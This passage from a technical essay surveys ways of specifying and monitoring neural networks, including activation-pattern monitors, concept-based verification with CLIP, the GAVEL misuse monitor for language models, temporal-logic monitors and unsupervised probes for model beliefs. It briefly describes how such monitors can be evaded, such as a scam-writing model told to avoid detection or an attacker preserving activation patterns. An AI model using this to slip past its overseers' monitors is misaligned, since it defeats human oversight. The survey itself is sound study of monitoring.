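In Network A, a pattern can be new to the monitor even when the output is correct. Suppose the monitor stores the patterns for every whole number from −10 to 10 except zero, so it contains "on, off" and "off, on". It raises an alarm at x = 0, where the output is correct. It raises no alarm at x = 1,000, although that input is far outside the range used to build the monitor, because the pattern is again "on, off". *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) also describes a monitor that stores each unit's smallest and largest activation, and that monitor would raise an alarm at x = 1,000.

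Other researchers changed which patterns the monitor stores. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) records patterns from wrong classifications as well as right ones. According to *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), some later detectors of unusual inputs still turn activations into on/off patterns but set the threshold at a percentile of the observed values.

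*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) turns Prophecy into a monitor of this second kind. The monitor learns rules for correct and incorrect outputs at every layer and takes a majority vote. The paper compares it with DeepInfer, which derives conditions on the input from the network's weights, and SelfChecker, which compares activations with those typical of each class. DeepInfer generally did best, even though two of the four researchers also develop Prophecy.

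In its published results, SelfChecker raised alarms on 60.6 per cent of wrong predictions and 2.0 per cent of correct ones. Pinconschi and colleagues struggled to reproduce the two existing tools' results even on the original data, and had more trouble running the tools on anything else. The tools also computed measures with the same name in different ways. These problems make published error rates for such monitors hard to compare. Pinconschi and colleagues add that the monitors apply mainly to inputs from the same distribution as the training data, which an engineer can't guarantee after deployment.

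Geng and colleagues also tried patterns as a defence against adversarial examples in VGG-19, an image classifier too large for current verifiers. The patterns covered about 40 per cent of the training images in each of five classes. The researchers took covered images that the network classified correctly and generated 100 misclassified versions of each. The patterns rejected all of them. However, the researchers used standard attacks, which aim only to change the network's answer. An attacker who knew about this defence could also try to preserve the pattern.

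### Is a mined pattern a requirement or a summary?

Suppose a mistake in training produced a version of network A that computes y = h1 + 2·h2, so that it outputs 8 at x = −4. Mining this faulty network would yield the rule "if h1 is off and h2 is on, then y = −2x", and a verifier would prove it. The rule is a specification in the sense that the network either satisfies or violates it, but it accurately describes the faulty behavior without identifying it as a fault. To find the fault, someone needs a requirement from another source, such as "y is the absolute value of x".

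For a network that predicts the noise an aircraft wing makes, Gopinath and colleagues mined rules for inputs on which the prediction was within 0.192 of the true value. Proving such a rule would require the true value for every input that meets it, and these values aren't available. They therefore proposed checking a weaker property, that the prediction stays within 0.192 of the range of outputs seen in training, which a network can satisfy even if it is wrong about every new input.

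The same gap exists in image classification. Geng and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the proved pattern for the digit 1 could serve as a candidate machine-checkable definition of that digit. They also show a test image that conflicts with the definition because the dataset labels it a 7, although their counts list no such image at δ = 0.99. They attribute the conflict to the data and argue that images like this one look ambiguous to people too. They may be right, but the proof can't confirm this because it establishes only how the network classifies images.

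High coverage doesn't solve this problem either. If a pattern is proved to guarantee the answer 0, then the more of the network's 0 images it covers, the closer it comes to being equivalent to "the network answers 0". For a single image, running the network already gives the answer. The proof also covers every other input that follows the pattern, but usually nobody can describe those inputs except by the pattern itself.

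Mined patterns are most useful when the requirement comes from a source other than the patterns themselves. In the drone proof described earlier, engineers chose the region of inputs and the advice that the network must give there. The pattern only connected the two, so it needed no meaning of its own. Prophecy's rules for repairing a network serve as a model of correct behaviour because people have labelled the training images. Its rules for detecting backdoor attacks (inputs with a hidden trigger that changes the answer) similarly come from samples that someone has sorted into clean and poisoned. In both cases the patterns extend human judgements to new inputs, and their accuracy depends on the data.

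If a verifier proves that an activation pattern leads to a particular answer, the rule holds even if the data it was mined from were unrepresentative, although it may cover few of the inputs that matter. The CLIP rules were unproven and supported only by the training data, and they failed on held-out images.

After updating a network, engineers could also check whether a mined rule proved for the old version still holds in the new one, and investigate if it doesn't. Some failures would be false alarms, since a harmless change such as swapping two hidden units can also break a rule.

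The patterns are hard to interpret, but none of these uses requires a person to understand them. The minimal pattern for the digit 0 is a list of 480 units, with no explanation of what each one does. For VGG-19, Geng and colleagues show that heat maps computed from the pattern's units alone highlight nearly the same parts of an image as ordinary heat maps. This suggests that those units carry much of the relevant information, but Geng and colleagues leave the question of what each one represents to future work. Prophecy can provide a different kind of explanation by showing a person a small set of pixels in a given image that guarantees a rule's conditions whatever the other pixels are. It can also find patterns for a human concept instead of an output, but someone then has to decide when the concept applies.

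## How can a formula refer to a human concept inside a network?

A program cannot check the statement "if the network predicts truck, the image contains wheels" until someone decides when "wheels" applies. This requires a grounding, a rule that determines whether each predicate with a human meaning is true of a network's state.

Network A shows how much can depend on this rule. Take the predicate "negative" and two formulas:

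- if negative, then y = −x;
- if not negative, then y = x.

If "negative" means h2 > 0, both formulas hold for every x from −10 to 10. If it means h2 > 1, the second formula fails at x = −0.5, where h2 and y are both 0.5. The first formula still holds, so a verifier that checked only that one would report a proof without detecting that the grounding was wrong.

The mistake is easy to find in network A because "negative" has an exact definition. Nobody has an exact definition of "wheels" in terms of pixels, so researchers use learned models as groundings.

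### A second network as a predicate

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, let a second network decide whether a concept applies. They call it a specification network. In their main example, a network f drives a car and has to slow down when a stop sign appears. They train another network, g, to recognise stop signs, and write the requirement as

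{ x1 = x2 } y1 ← f(x1), y2 ← g(x2) { if y2 = yes, then y1 = decelerate }.

The precondition requires both networks to receive the same picture. To check the formula, a verifier searches for a picture on which g outputs "yes" and f outputs something other than "decelerate". Xie and colleagues extended the verifier Marabou to accept several networks at once, without substantial changes to its core.

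Xie and colleagues tested the simpler requirement "if g recognises class c, then f answers c" on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. For the digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every case except one, where it ran out of time. For the traffic signs, it proved the requirement for all the networks. They suspect it succeeded because they had shrunk the pictures to 16 by 16 pixels. The networks were also tiny. The specification networks for traffic signs had three hidden layers of five units each.

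A proof of this kind shows that f agrees with g. If both networks fail to detect a stop sign with a sticker on it, the condition "g answers yes" is false and the formula is true. A specification network that never answered "yes" would make every such formula true. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different design, so the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

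They also use an autoencoder as a specification network, to limit which inputs the specification covers. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it usually does this badly for inputs unlike its training data. Adding the condition "the autoencoder's error is at most ε" therefore excludes many of the meaningless pixel patterns that verifiers otherwise return as counterexamples.

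### Con-spec and the strength predicate

The stop-sign formula mentions only the inputs and outputs of f. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, connect concepts to a classifier's hidden activations. Their language, Con-spec, has a short grammar:

```
E ::= >(x, con1, con2) | predict(x, c) | not E | E and E | E or E
```

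The predicate predict(x, c) is true if the classifier assigns image x to class c. The strength predicate, which they shorten to "con1 > con2", is true if the first concept is more strongly present than the second. A typical specification is

predict(truck) → wheels > ears.

A comparison such as "wheels > ears" doesn't require choosing a minimum strength for the wheels signal. But it can also be true of a picture that contains neither, if the picture matches wheels even slightly better than ears.

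Con-spec defines "x has concept con" to mean that con is stronger than every other concept on the list. Taken literally, this allows an image only one concept, because "metallic" and "wheels" can't each be stronger than the other. One of the paper's example formulas is about images that have both, so no image meets its condition and every classifier satisfies it. Mangal and colleagues usually avoid this problem by comparing a concept only with concepts irrelevant to the image, which requires knowing which concepts those are.

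### From captions to activations

A function called rep measures a concept's strength by giving each concept a number for each image. The grammar doesn't determine how rep computes this number, so any function of the right type would do. Mangal and colleagues build theirs from CLIP.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a list of 512 numbers. Training pushed the lists for an image and its caption towards the same direction. Mangal and colleagues found a direction for "metallic" without using any images labelled "metallic". They put captions such as "a photo of a metallic object" through the text encoder and averaged the resulting lists to get the direction, q. The strength of "metallic" in an image is the cosine of the angle between q and the image's list, which ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction).

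So far, the strengths describe CLIP's own state. The classifier under study is ResNet18, an image network with its own 512 activations before its last layer. To translate its activations w into CLIP's space, Mangal and colleagues fit an affine map,

r(w) = Mw + d,

choosing the table M and the list d to minimise the average squared distance between r(w) and CLIP's list for the same image. The strength of a concept in ResNet18 is then the cosine between r(w) and q.

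Suppose CLIP's lists had only two numbers, with wheels in the direction (1, 0) and ears in the direction (0, 1). If r(w) is (3, 1), the strengths of wheels and ears are about 0.95 and 0.32, so "wheels > ears" is true. If r(w) is (−1, −3), the strengths are about −0.32 and −0.95, so "wheels > ears" is also true, although the image matches neither concept.

Comparing the two cosines here is linear, even though cosines themselves aren't, because both are divided by the length of r(w), which cancels. In the first case, this leaves 3 > 1. Since r is also affine, the strength predicate becomes a single linear inequality on ResNet18's activations. It is in effect a linear probe whose weights come from captions and the affine map.

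### Moving the check to the last part of the network

Mangal and colleagues split the classifier f into an encoder, which turns an image into the activations w, and a head, which turns w into class scores. They prove that, for any Con-spec formula e and any set of images B,

f satisfies e on B if and only if the head satisfies e on encoder(B),

where encoder(B) is the set of activations that the images in B produce. On the right-hand side, the concept strengths are calculated directly from w.

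The proof is by induction on the formula. Each basic predicate depends on the image only through w, so it has the same value whether it is computed from the image or from w. "Not", "and" and "or" preserve this agreement. Every image in B leads to a state in encoder(B), and every state in encoder(B) comes from some image in B, so a formula holds for all images in B exactly when it holds for all states in encoder(B).

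The verifier therefore only has to analyse the affine map and ResNet18's head, which is a single linear layer. It can ignore ResNet18's encoder and CLIP's image encoder.

The theorem doesn't describe encoder(B), and nobody has a formula for the activations that realistic photographs produce. Mangal and colleagues instead use boxes, in which each activation can take any value between its smallest and largest values in a group of images. A proof over the box covers those images, but a counterexample in the box may be a state that no image produces, like (4, 3) in network A. A new photograph's activations may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

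### What the ResNet18 study found

Mangal and colleagues used RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes. People had labelled each photograph for 18 attributes, such as wheels, wings and text. An attribute counted as relevant to a class if more than 70 per cent of the class's training images had it. Trucks had six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones, which gave 72 predicates of the form "relevant > irrelevant". The ten classes together gave 522 predicates.

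On test images, the affine map explained about 79 per cent of the variation in CLIP's activations (R² = 0.786). The researchers then checked how often the predicates held on test images of the class they were written for. For trucks and cars, the rates were consistently high except for truck predicates involving text. The results were similar whether the strengths came directly from CLIP or from ResNet18 through the map.

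This check is weaker than it may seem, because "wheels > tail" would hold for nearly every truck even if the "wheels" direction tracked vehicles in general. A stricter test would compare trucks whose wheels are visible with trucks whose wheels are hidden.

CLIP can match a caption closely with an image for reasons unrelated to the image's visible content. In *If CLIP Could Talk*, Esfandiarpoor, Menghini and Bach (2024) trained a language model to write descriptions that CLIP and similar models match closely with images of a given concept. For flower species, these descriptions raised CLIP's accuracy from 63 to 74 per cent, yet 45 per cent of them contained no useful information about the flower. Of the informative ones, 64 per cent described something other than its appearance, such as where it grows. These results are a reason to worry about CLIP's direction for "wheels", but they don't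 show that it is wrong, because they concern flowers and whole descriptions.

Mangal and colleagues also report images on which the map fails to reproduce CLIP's state. CLIP correctly classifies one image as a plane, but ResNet18 labels it "ship", and so does CLIP's classification method when applied to ResNet18's translated activations. CLIP correctly classifies another image as a ship, but ResNet18 and its translated activations both give "frog". They present these images as evidence against faithful alignment, which would require r(w) to equal CLIP's list for every image.

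If classifiers were perfectly aligned with CLIP, though, the strength of "wheels" would depend only on CLIP's representation of the picture and would be the same for all of them. In the two examples, the translated activations reproduce ResNet18's mistake, as a measurement of ResNet18's own state should. The remaining 21 per cent of variation may therefore include real differences between the models as well as errors in the map, and R² can't separate the two.

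For the proofs, Mangal and colleagues kept only the predicates that held on more than 95 per cent of the training images. To check "predict(truck) → wheels > ears", a solver searched a box in activation space for any point that the head classifies as a truck but where ears are at least as strong as wheels. It also measured the largest violation in the box. Each check took at most a few seconds.

Mangal and colleagues tried three kinds of box for each class. The first enclosed all the images that ResNet18 assigned to the class, and the second only those it assigned correctly. The third came from activation patterns extracted with the 2019 method described earlier, which gave 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars. For every specification, violations were smaller in the second box than in the first, and smaller still in the pattern boxes. They conclude that the properties hold "only in small regions".

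They interpret the smaller violations as a sign that the model uses more appropriate concepts when its answer is right. But the second box lies inside the first, and the largest violation can't increase when a box shrinks, so the comparison would give this result whatever concepts the model used. Three of the pattern boxes had no violations, but each contained the activations of only one image.

Mangal and colleagues describe formulas such as "predict(truck) → wheels > ears" as checks that the model predicts trucks for the right reasons. But such a formula can hold even if the head doesn't use the wheels direction, just as a probe can accurately detect a concept that the network doesn't use.

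Con-spec is early work, tested on two image models and ten classes. The Con-spec paper suggests checking the formulas at run time, which would avoid having to describe all realistic images in advance. Other researchers have since built monitors that check concepts while a model runs, including some for language models.

### GAVEL's rules for language models

*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) monitors conversations with rules over 23 "cognitive elements". These include instructions to the user ("click", "send money"), kinds of conduct ("threaten", "pretend to be human") and topics ("taxation", "payment tools"). In practice, each element is whatever a trained detector responds to, so "cognitive" need not imply anything about thought.

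To train the detector for "threaten", the researchers collected a few hundred threatening sentences and asked the language model to think about threats while revising each one. As it wrote, they recorded the outputs of its attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. In Mistral-7B, a small language model, layers 13 to 26 worked best. A small recurrent network then learned to predict from these activations which elements, such as "threaten", are present at each token. It can report several at once, although each training example had only one label.

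GAVEL then combines the detections over a window of tokens. For each element, it stores 1 if the element has appeared anywhere in the window and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, the window usually covered the whole conversation. The rules are Boolean formulas over these 23 values. For scams in which a caller pretends to be from the tax office, the rule is

threaten and taxation.

If the detector finds taxation at token 40 and a threat at token 300, the rule becomes true at token 300. The system can then stop the model, replace its answer or steer its activations, although the experiments evaluated only detection.

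Users can change a rule without retraining the detector and see which elements and tokens triggered it, but they can also write the wrong rule. In the paper's phishing example, the readable version of the rule covers content that tells someone to click, grant access or give personal information. The formula instead uses "click", "provide or give" and the *topic* of personal information, so an article about protecting personal information would satisfy it even if every detection were correct.

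### How well GAVEL worked

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine kinds of misuse. For each, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 conversations with the misuse, 50 of which served to set the detection thresholds, and 500 harmless conversations on similar subjects. GPT-5 checked them. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of misuse that a method catches and the share of harmless conversations that it leaves alone. The following averages are for Mistral-7B:

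| Method | Balanced accuracy | False alarms on similar harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.96 | under 1% |
| Llama Guard 4, a text classifier from Meta | 0.93 | 3% |
| Activation classifier trained on whole misuse categories | 0.92 | 7% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.69 | 0% |

The researchers wrote GAVEL's rules for these nine categories, whereas the moderation services have their own policies. Some services, for example, don't try to detect harm related to elections. GPT-4 is a fairer comparison because it received the definitions behind the rules. It caught about 94 per cent of the misuse on average, the same as GAVEL.

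When the researchers padded the harmful text with unrelated chatter, GAVEL caught 86 per cent of the tax scams and GPT-4 caught none. But when they told the model writing the scam to avoid detection, GAVEL caught 71 per cent and GPT-4 caught 91 per cent. The detectors also worked in Spanish and Mandarin, although the researchers trained them on English sentences, and added less than 1 per cent to the running time.

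The test conversations came from the same model that generated the detectors' training sentences, so the main results may overstate GAVEL's performance. GAVEL raised false alarms in 8.8 per cent of harmless conversations from the UltraChat dataset and 0.8 per cent of those from DialogSum. The paper reports false-alarm rates of 0, 4 and 14 per cent for online shopping scams in different experiments.

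Suppose one conversation in a thousand involves misuse. Among 100,000 conversations, a monitor that catches 94 per cent of misuse would catch 94 of the 100 cases. At UltraChat's false-alarm rate, it would also stop about 8,800 harmless conversations, so about one alarm in a hundred would be correct. At DialogSum's rate, about one alarm in ten would be correct.

Rozenfeld and colleagues also used an automated tool to write elements and rules for data from three existing collections. The resulting detectors caught 76 per cent of phishing examples and between 91 and 98 per cent of examples in the other categories. These figures don't include false alarms.

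The training method supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that activation monitoring reveals what the model "is actually doing". The detector for "threaten" was trained on text that the model wrote while revising threats and thinking about them, so it might respond the same way when the model makes a threat, translates one or warns a user about one. Testing those cases separately would show whether it detects the act of threatening, as its name implies.

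### Rules that remember order

GAVEL's window records that two elements have occurred but not which came first. Consider a rule against demanding payment after a threat, and two conversations:

| Turn | Conversation 1 | Conversation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threat | Payment |
| 2 | Neither | Neither |
| 3 | Payment | Threat |

In the first conversation, a caller threatens someone with arrest and then asks for money. In the second, a customer pays for an order and later asks for help with a threatening message. After turn 3, the window holds the same values for both, so "threat and payment" is true of both and no Boolean formula over those values can separate them. Shortening the window to two turns doesn't solve the problem, because it would miss the first conversation once the threat had dropped out.

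Temporal logic adds operators that refer to other moments in a run. The past-time formula

payment now, and threat at some earlier turn

is true at turn 3 of the first conversation and never true in the second. A monitor needs only one stored value to check it. The value starts at 0 and changes to 1 after the first turn with a threat. At each turn, the monitor raises an alarm if the value is already 1 and the detector finds payment.

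This memory also preserves mistakes. If a detector wrongly finds a threat in one turn in a thousand, and its errors are independent, then after 100 turns the stored value will be wrong in almost 10 per cent of harmless conversations. Every later mention of payment in those conversations would raise a false alarm.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) applies temporal formulas to machines that observe their surroundings through sensors. An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A predicate is true if the embedding is close enough to a reference embedding, such as that of a picture of the goal. Users can define a predicate with an example instead of a caption, but they must still choose a distance measure and a threshold. If the encoder places two different scenes close together, the formula will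 treat them alike.

### Monitors that read only inputs and outputs

Checking the formula about payment and threats doesn't require access to activations. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) check temporal formulas on systems whose internals are inaccessible. Their method, TRAC, uses a labelling function that reads the inputs and outputs so far and determines which predicates are true. This function can be ordinary software or another language model.

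After each step, TRAC rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run must satisfy. Under the rule "no shipping until payment is confirmed", the formula stays the same if neither event happens. If payment comes first, the remaining requirement becomes "true", and if shipping comes first, it becomes "false". Some rules never reach either result. For example, a monitor can never report a violation of "every valid invoice must eventually be paid", because payment might still arrive.

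In tests on simulated deliveries, cooking and science experiments, language models were often poor at applying such rules to a whole log themselves. Their accuracy fell as the events got further apart and as the number of rules and predicates grew. Small models that only labelled individual events, with TRAC handling the logic, did at least as well as the most capable models judging the whole log.

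The same temporal formula can state a behavioural property or an internal one, depending on whether its terms are grounded in text or activations. Two models that write the same text always get the same verdict from a program that looks for threats in the text, but they may get different verdicts from GAVEL's detector, which looks for threats in the activations. Activations may contain information that the text leaves out, as in GAVEL's test of medical advice with hidden advertising, where it caught 73 per cent of cases and GPT-4 caught 24. But each new model needs a newly trained detector, whereas a text-based labeller can work with any model.

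### How detector errors affect the verdict

Alamdari and colleagues prove that when TRAC reports a violation, nothing that happens later could make the run satisfy the formula, assuming the labelling function never makes a mistake. Similarly, Mangal and colleagues' proofs are sound only for the meaning that their concept map gives to the predicates. In all these methods the logic is exact, but the guarantee covers a concept only as the detector identifies it. People who know how a detector works may also find ways to evade it.

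The structure of a formula affects how much detector errors change its result. If two detectors each catch 95 per cent of real cases, independently, "A and B" catches only about 90 per cent. With "or", false alarms accumulate. GAVEL's rule for online shopping scams includes "any of seven instructions to the user". If each instruction's detector had a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, again independently, at least one would be wrong in about 7 per cent of harmless conversations. "Not" reverses the effect of an error, so in a rule such as "threat and not fiction", wrongly detecting fiction would make the rule miss a real threat.

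Engineers can account for some of this uncertainty by giving each predicate a margin, which is positive if the predicate is true and negative if it is false. In signal temporal logic, the margin of "A and B" is the smaller of the two margins, and that of "A or B" is the larger. If each estimated margin is wrong by at most 0.2, so is the margin of the combined formula. With estimated margins of 0.6 for "threat" and 0.3 for "payment", "threat and payment" has an estimated margin of 0.3. Its actual margin is at least 0.1, so it must be true. If the estimate for "payment" were 0.1, the monitor couldn't determine whether the formula was true.

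*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning for past-time formulas. It estimates the margins from images and bounds the error by conformal prediction. Conformal prediction compares the estimates with true values on a held-out set of runs, then sets a bound large enough to cover, for example, 95 per cent of new cases. The guarantee accounts for the detector's errors, but it is statistical and assumes that new runs resemble the held-out ones. It also requires true values for the held-out runs, which are harder to get for language models. Engineers can measure the distance between a car and an obstacle, but they have no comparable instrument for telling whether a model is making a threat or only quoting one.

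## When does an internal state count as a proposition or a belief?

Detectors like GAVEL's link a model's activations to single concepts, such as "threat" or "payment". A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the caller threatened the customer", and believing it means taking it to be true. A formula about beliefs therefore needs a rule that links internal states to whole propositions. Logicians have stated such rules exactly for small networks in which a designer decides what each unit represents. Nobody decides this for a language model, so researchers have to look for the rule in the trained network, and they need a way to tell whether they have found it.

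### Network states as sets of interpretations

*A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) defines what it means for a network to encode a logical theory. An interpretation assigns "true" or "false" to every basic statement, and an interpretation is a model of a theory if it makes all the theory's sentences true. An encoding map sends each network state to the set of interpretations compatible with that state. For example, if a state settles only that A is false and B is true, the set contains every interpretation in which A is false and B is true, whether C is true or false.

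Their simplest example has two neurons, one for A and one for B, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Each neuron has a bias of 2, a connection of weight −1 to itself and a connection of weight −1.5 to the other. At every step, a neuron becomes 1 if its total input is at least zero and 0 otherwise.

| Current state (A, B) | Total at neuron A | Total at neuron B | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
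| (1, 1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | (1, 1) |

From any starting state, the network eventually alternates between (0, 0) and (1, 1). The map sends (1, 1) to the interpretations in which A and B are both true, and (0, 0) to those in which both are false. Together, these interpretations are exactly the models of "A and B, or neither".

In general, Odense and d'Avila Garcez collect the interpretations of all the long-run states into one set. The network is a neural model of a theory if this set isn't empty and every interpretation in it is a model of the theory. It is a semantic encoding of the theory if, in addition, the sentences true in every interpretation in the set are exactly those that follow from the theory. The two-neuron network is a neural model of "if A then B", which is true in both long-run states. It isn't a semantic encoding, because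 "if B then A" is also true in both states but doesn't follow from "if A then B".

Neither long-run state by itself means "A and B, or neither". A monitor that checked the network once would find "A and B" or "not A and not B", depending on the timing. Because the theory describes the whole cycle, the definition doesn't determine which proposition a language model's state expresses at a particular token unless someone treats that state as the end of a computation.

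Giving each statement its own neuron also takes too many neurons, at least as many as the theory has basic statements. Another of their examples avoids this by using two neurons to pick out one of four objects, a, b, c or d, and two more to indicate whether that object has each of two properties. Each state then carries information about only one object, so recovering the full theory means taking the interpretations compatible with all the long-run states. The earlier example instead pooled the interpretations compatible with any of them. No interpretation there would be compatible with all the states, since A can't be both true and false.

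### The trouble with free choice of a map

Under this definition, the theory a network encodes depends on the encoding map. For example, a network with a single stable state can encode any theory, because we can choose a map that sends that state to the theory's models.

d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, compare this with an old problem in the philosophy of mind. John Searle argued that if one may match physical states with computational states at will, the wall behind him runs the word processor WordStar. The usual replies restrict the matching. Some philosophers require that the states carry information about the outside world, others that the parts of the system relate to one another as the parts of the computation do, and others that the computation benefits the organism. d'Avila Garcez and Odense favour a version of the last idea, in which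 an encoding matters if it affects how well the network can learn its data. They concede that nobody has yet found general conditions for a suitable map.

One partial restriction is to let each basic statement depend on a single neuron and to interpret every neuron's values in the same way. This rules out taking 0 to mean "true" for neuron B alone, which would make the two-neuron network encode "exactly one of A and B". But the restriction is far too strict for language models, whose representations usually spread over many neurons.

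### Inference as the spread of activation

An older line of work treats a network's dynamics as inference. In *Nonmonotonic Inferences in Neural Networks* (1991), Christian Balkenius and Peter Gärdenfors represented each piece of information as a pattern of activation. If the network starts from the pattern for one piece of information and settles into a state that includes the pattern for another, the second counts as inferred from the first.

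Suppose a network has units for "penguin", "bird" and "flies", and a unit switches on when its total input reaches 1. "Penguin" sends 1 to "bird" and −2 to "flies", and "bird" sends 1 to "flies". Switching on "bird" therefore switches on "flies". Switching on "penguin" also switches on "bird", but "flies" receives 1 − 2 = −1 and stays off. The network infers that birds fly and that penguins are birds, but not that penguins fly. This reasoning is nonmonotonic, meaning that further information can remove a conclusion. Balkenius and Gärdenfors proved that inference of this kind satisfies some of the basic postulates of nonmonotonic logic.

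In 2001, Hannes Leitgeb proved that a known system of rules for "typically" statements is sound and complete for finite inhibition nets without loops. His inhibition nets are networks in which connections can block other connections. Soundness means that every such net satisfies the rules, and completeness means that the rules are enough to derive every principle that all such nets satisfy. One of the rules is that if birds typically fly, then whatever is typically true of birds is typically true of flying birds.

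Caleb Kisby, Saúl Blanco and Lawrence Moss added learning in *The Logic of Hebbian Learning* (2022). Hebb's rule strengthens the connection between units that are active together. Suppose "penguin" and "flies" are both switched on once in the penguin network. This also turns on "bird", and the rule adds 1 to each connection between active units. "Bird" now sends 2 to "flies" and "penguin" sends −1, so "penguin" alone switches on "flies". Their logic has formulas for what is typically true and for what will be true after such an update, and they proved the logic sound for layered networks. In 2024 they considered a network that repeats the update until nothing changes. They showed how to translate any formula about the result into a formula about the network before it learned, so a complete logic for the untrained network gives a complete one for learning.

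These logics apply to networks with on/off units, in which the designer assigns a meaning to each pattern and learning only strengthens connections. The proofs don't carry over to transformers, whose activations vary continuously and whose training both strengthens and weakens connections. In particular, the proofs assume that someone has already identified the pattern for "penguin", and the difficulty with language models is finding such a pattern for "true".

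### Using negation to look for truth

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find this pattern without labeling statements as true or false. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on a statement and its negation having opposite truth values. For each yes-or-no question q, they write two texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". They record the model's activations for both and adjust them so that a probe can't succeed just by detecting the word "yes". A linear probe then assigns each text a number p between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that its answer is right.

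Training minimises the average over all pairs of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would also make this term zero, so the confidence term, on the right, pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. If p(x⁺) = 0.9 and p(x⁻) = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both probabilities are 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

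A good probe of an internal state should give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. Anyone can check this formal requirement without knowing which of the two is true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. The hope was that few features of a text other than its truth would meet this requirement.

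### Why other features pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features satisfy the requirement. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Now define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

The two values add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answers are exactly those of h. For 100 questions there are 2^100 such rules, and the one that gives the correct answers has the same loss as all the others, including the one that gets every answer wrong.

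CCS uses linear probes, which can't compute most of these rules from the activations, but they may still be able to compute the troublesome ones. Suppose a model's activations for x⁺ are (t, s), where t is 1 if the stated answer is correct and −1 if it isn't, and s is 1 if a character called Alice would agree with the answer and −1 if she wouldn't. The activations for x⁻ are then (−t, −s). A linear probe with weights (5, 0) detects correctness, and one with weights (0, 5) detects Alice's opinion. Both have a loss of about 0.00004. If Alice's opinion moved the activations by 2 instead of 1, the probe for Alice's opinion would have a lower loss than a correctness probe with weights of the same size, and training would tend to find it first.

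Farquhar and colleagues found this kind of failure in real models, where the unsupervised methods seemed to pick out whichever feature was most prominent. *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, a talk about the work, describes an experiment in which the task was to classify what a text is about, such as a company or an animal. The researchers added a character called Alice, an anti-capitalist who always answers wrongly about companies and correctly about everything else. About half the probes learned to predict Alice's answers instead of the correct ones.

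Extending the requirement to "and", "or" and every other logical connective wouldn't solve this problem. The probe's answers would then have to form a consistent interpretation, in the sense Odense and d'Avila Garcez use, but the true state of the world is only one of many such interpretations. The contents of a novel or the opinions of a perfectly consistent liar could also pass every logical test. Coherence can therefore show that something in the network behaves like a description of a world, but not that the model believes that description.

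Richer logical tests rule out some rival interpretations of an internal state. For example, the feature "most people believe this" passes a test based on negation but fails one based on "and". If one of three people believes both A and B, one believes only A, and one believes only B, then most of them believe A and most believe B, but most reject "A and B".

### Newer attempts without labels

Researchers still use consistency as a source of supervision. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents CCS as a predecessor and reports that a newer unsupervised method can match or exceed human supervision on various tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant. The method searches for labels that the model can easily predict from one another. These results are good evidence that pretrained models already contain much of what human labels would teach them. They are weaker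 evidence about belief, because success on tasks that people can grade shows only that the model's most predictable labels agree with human labels on those tasks.

*3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation* covers the harder case, in which people can't grade the answers. The first challenge is that a dataset may contain a feature that is more prominent to the model than truth, and that people may be unable to detect. One hope is to find several different predictors, since one of them might correspond to the truth. Another is to use a few easy questions with known answers to choose among them.

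In the Alice example, one question with a known answer about a company would be enough to choose the right direction. Easy questions would help much less in ruling out a predictor of what experts will accept, because it would agree with the truth on every question whose answer people know. It might differ from the truth only on the questions people wanted the method to answer.

### Four standards for a belief

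If consistency isn't enough, what else should a probe have to show? Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They look for an internal mark by which a model distinguishes true claims from false ones and which helps determine its output. Each standard comes in degrees, so turning them into a specification requires thresholds. One possible version, for a probe p, is:

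| Standard | A condition one could check | A rival that might still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | p is right about 95% of a set of settled facts | "true and easy to verify online" |
| Coherence | p(s) + p(not s) is within 0.05 of 1, and paraphrases get similar values | "true according to Alice" |
| Uniformity | the same p works for cities, numbers and people | "accepted by scientists" |
| Use | changing the state that p detects changes the output as a change of belief should | "what the user wants to hear" |

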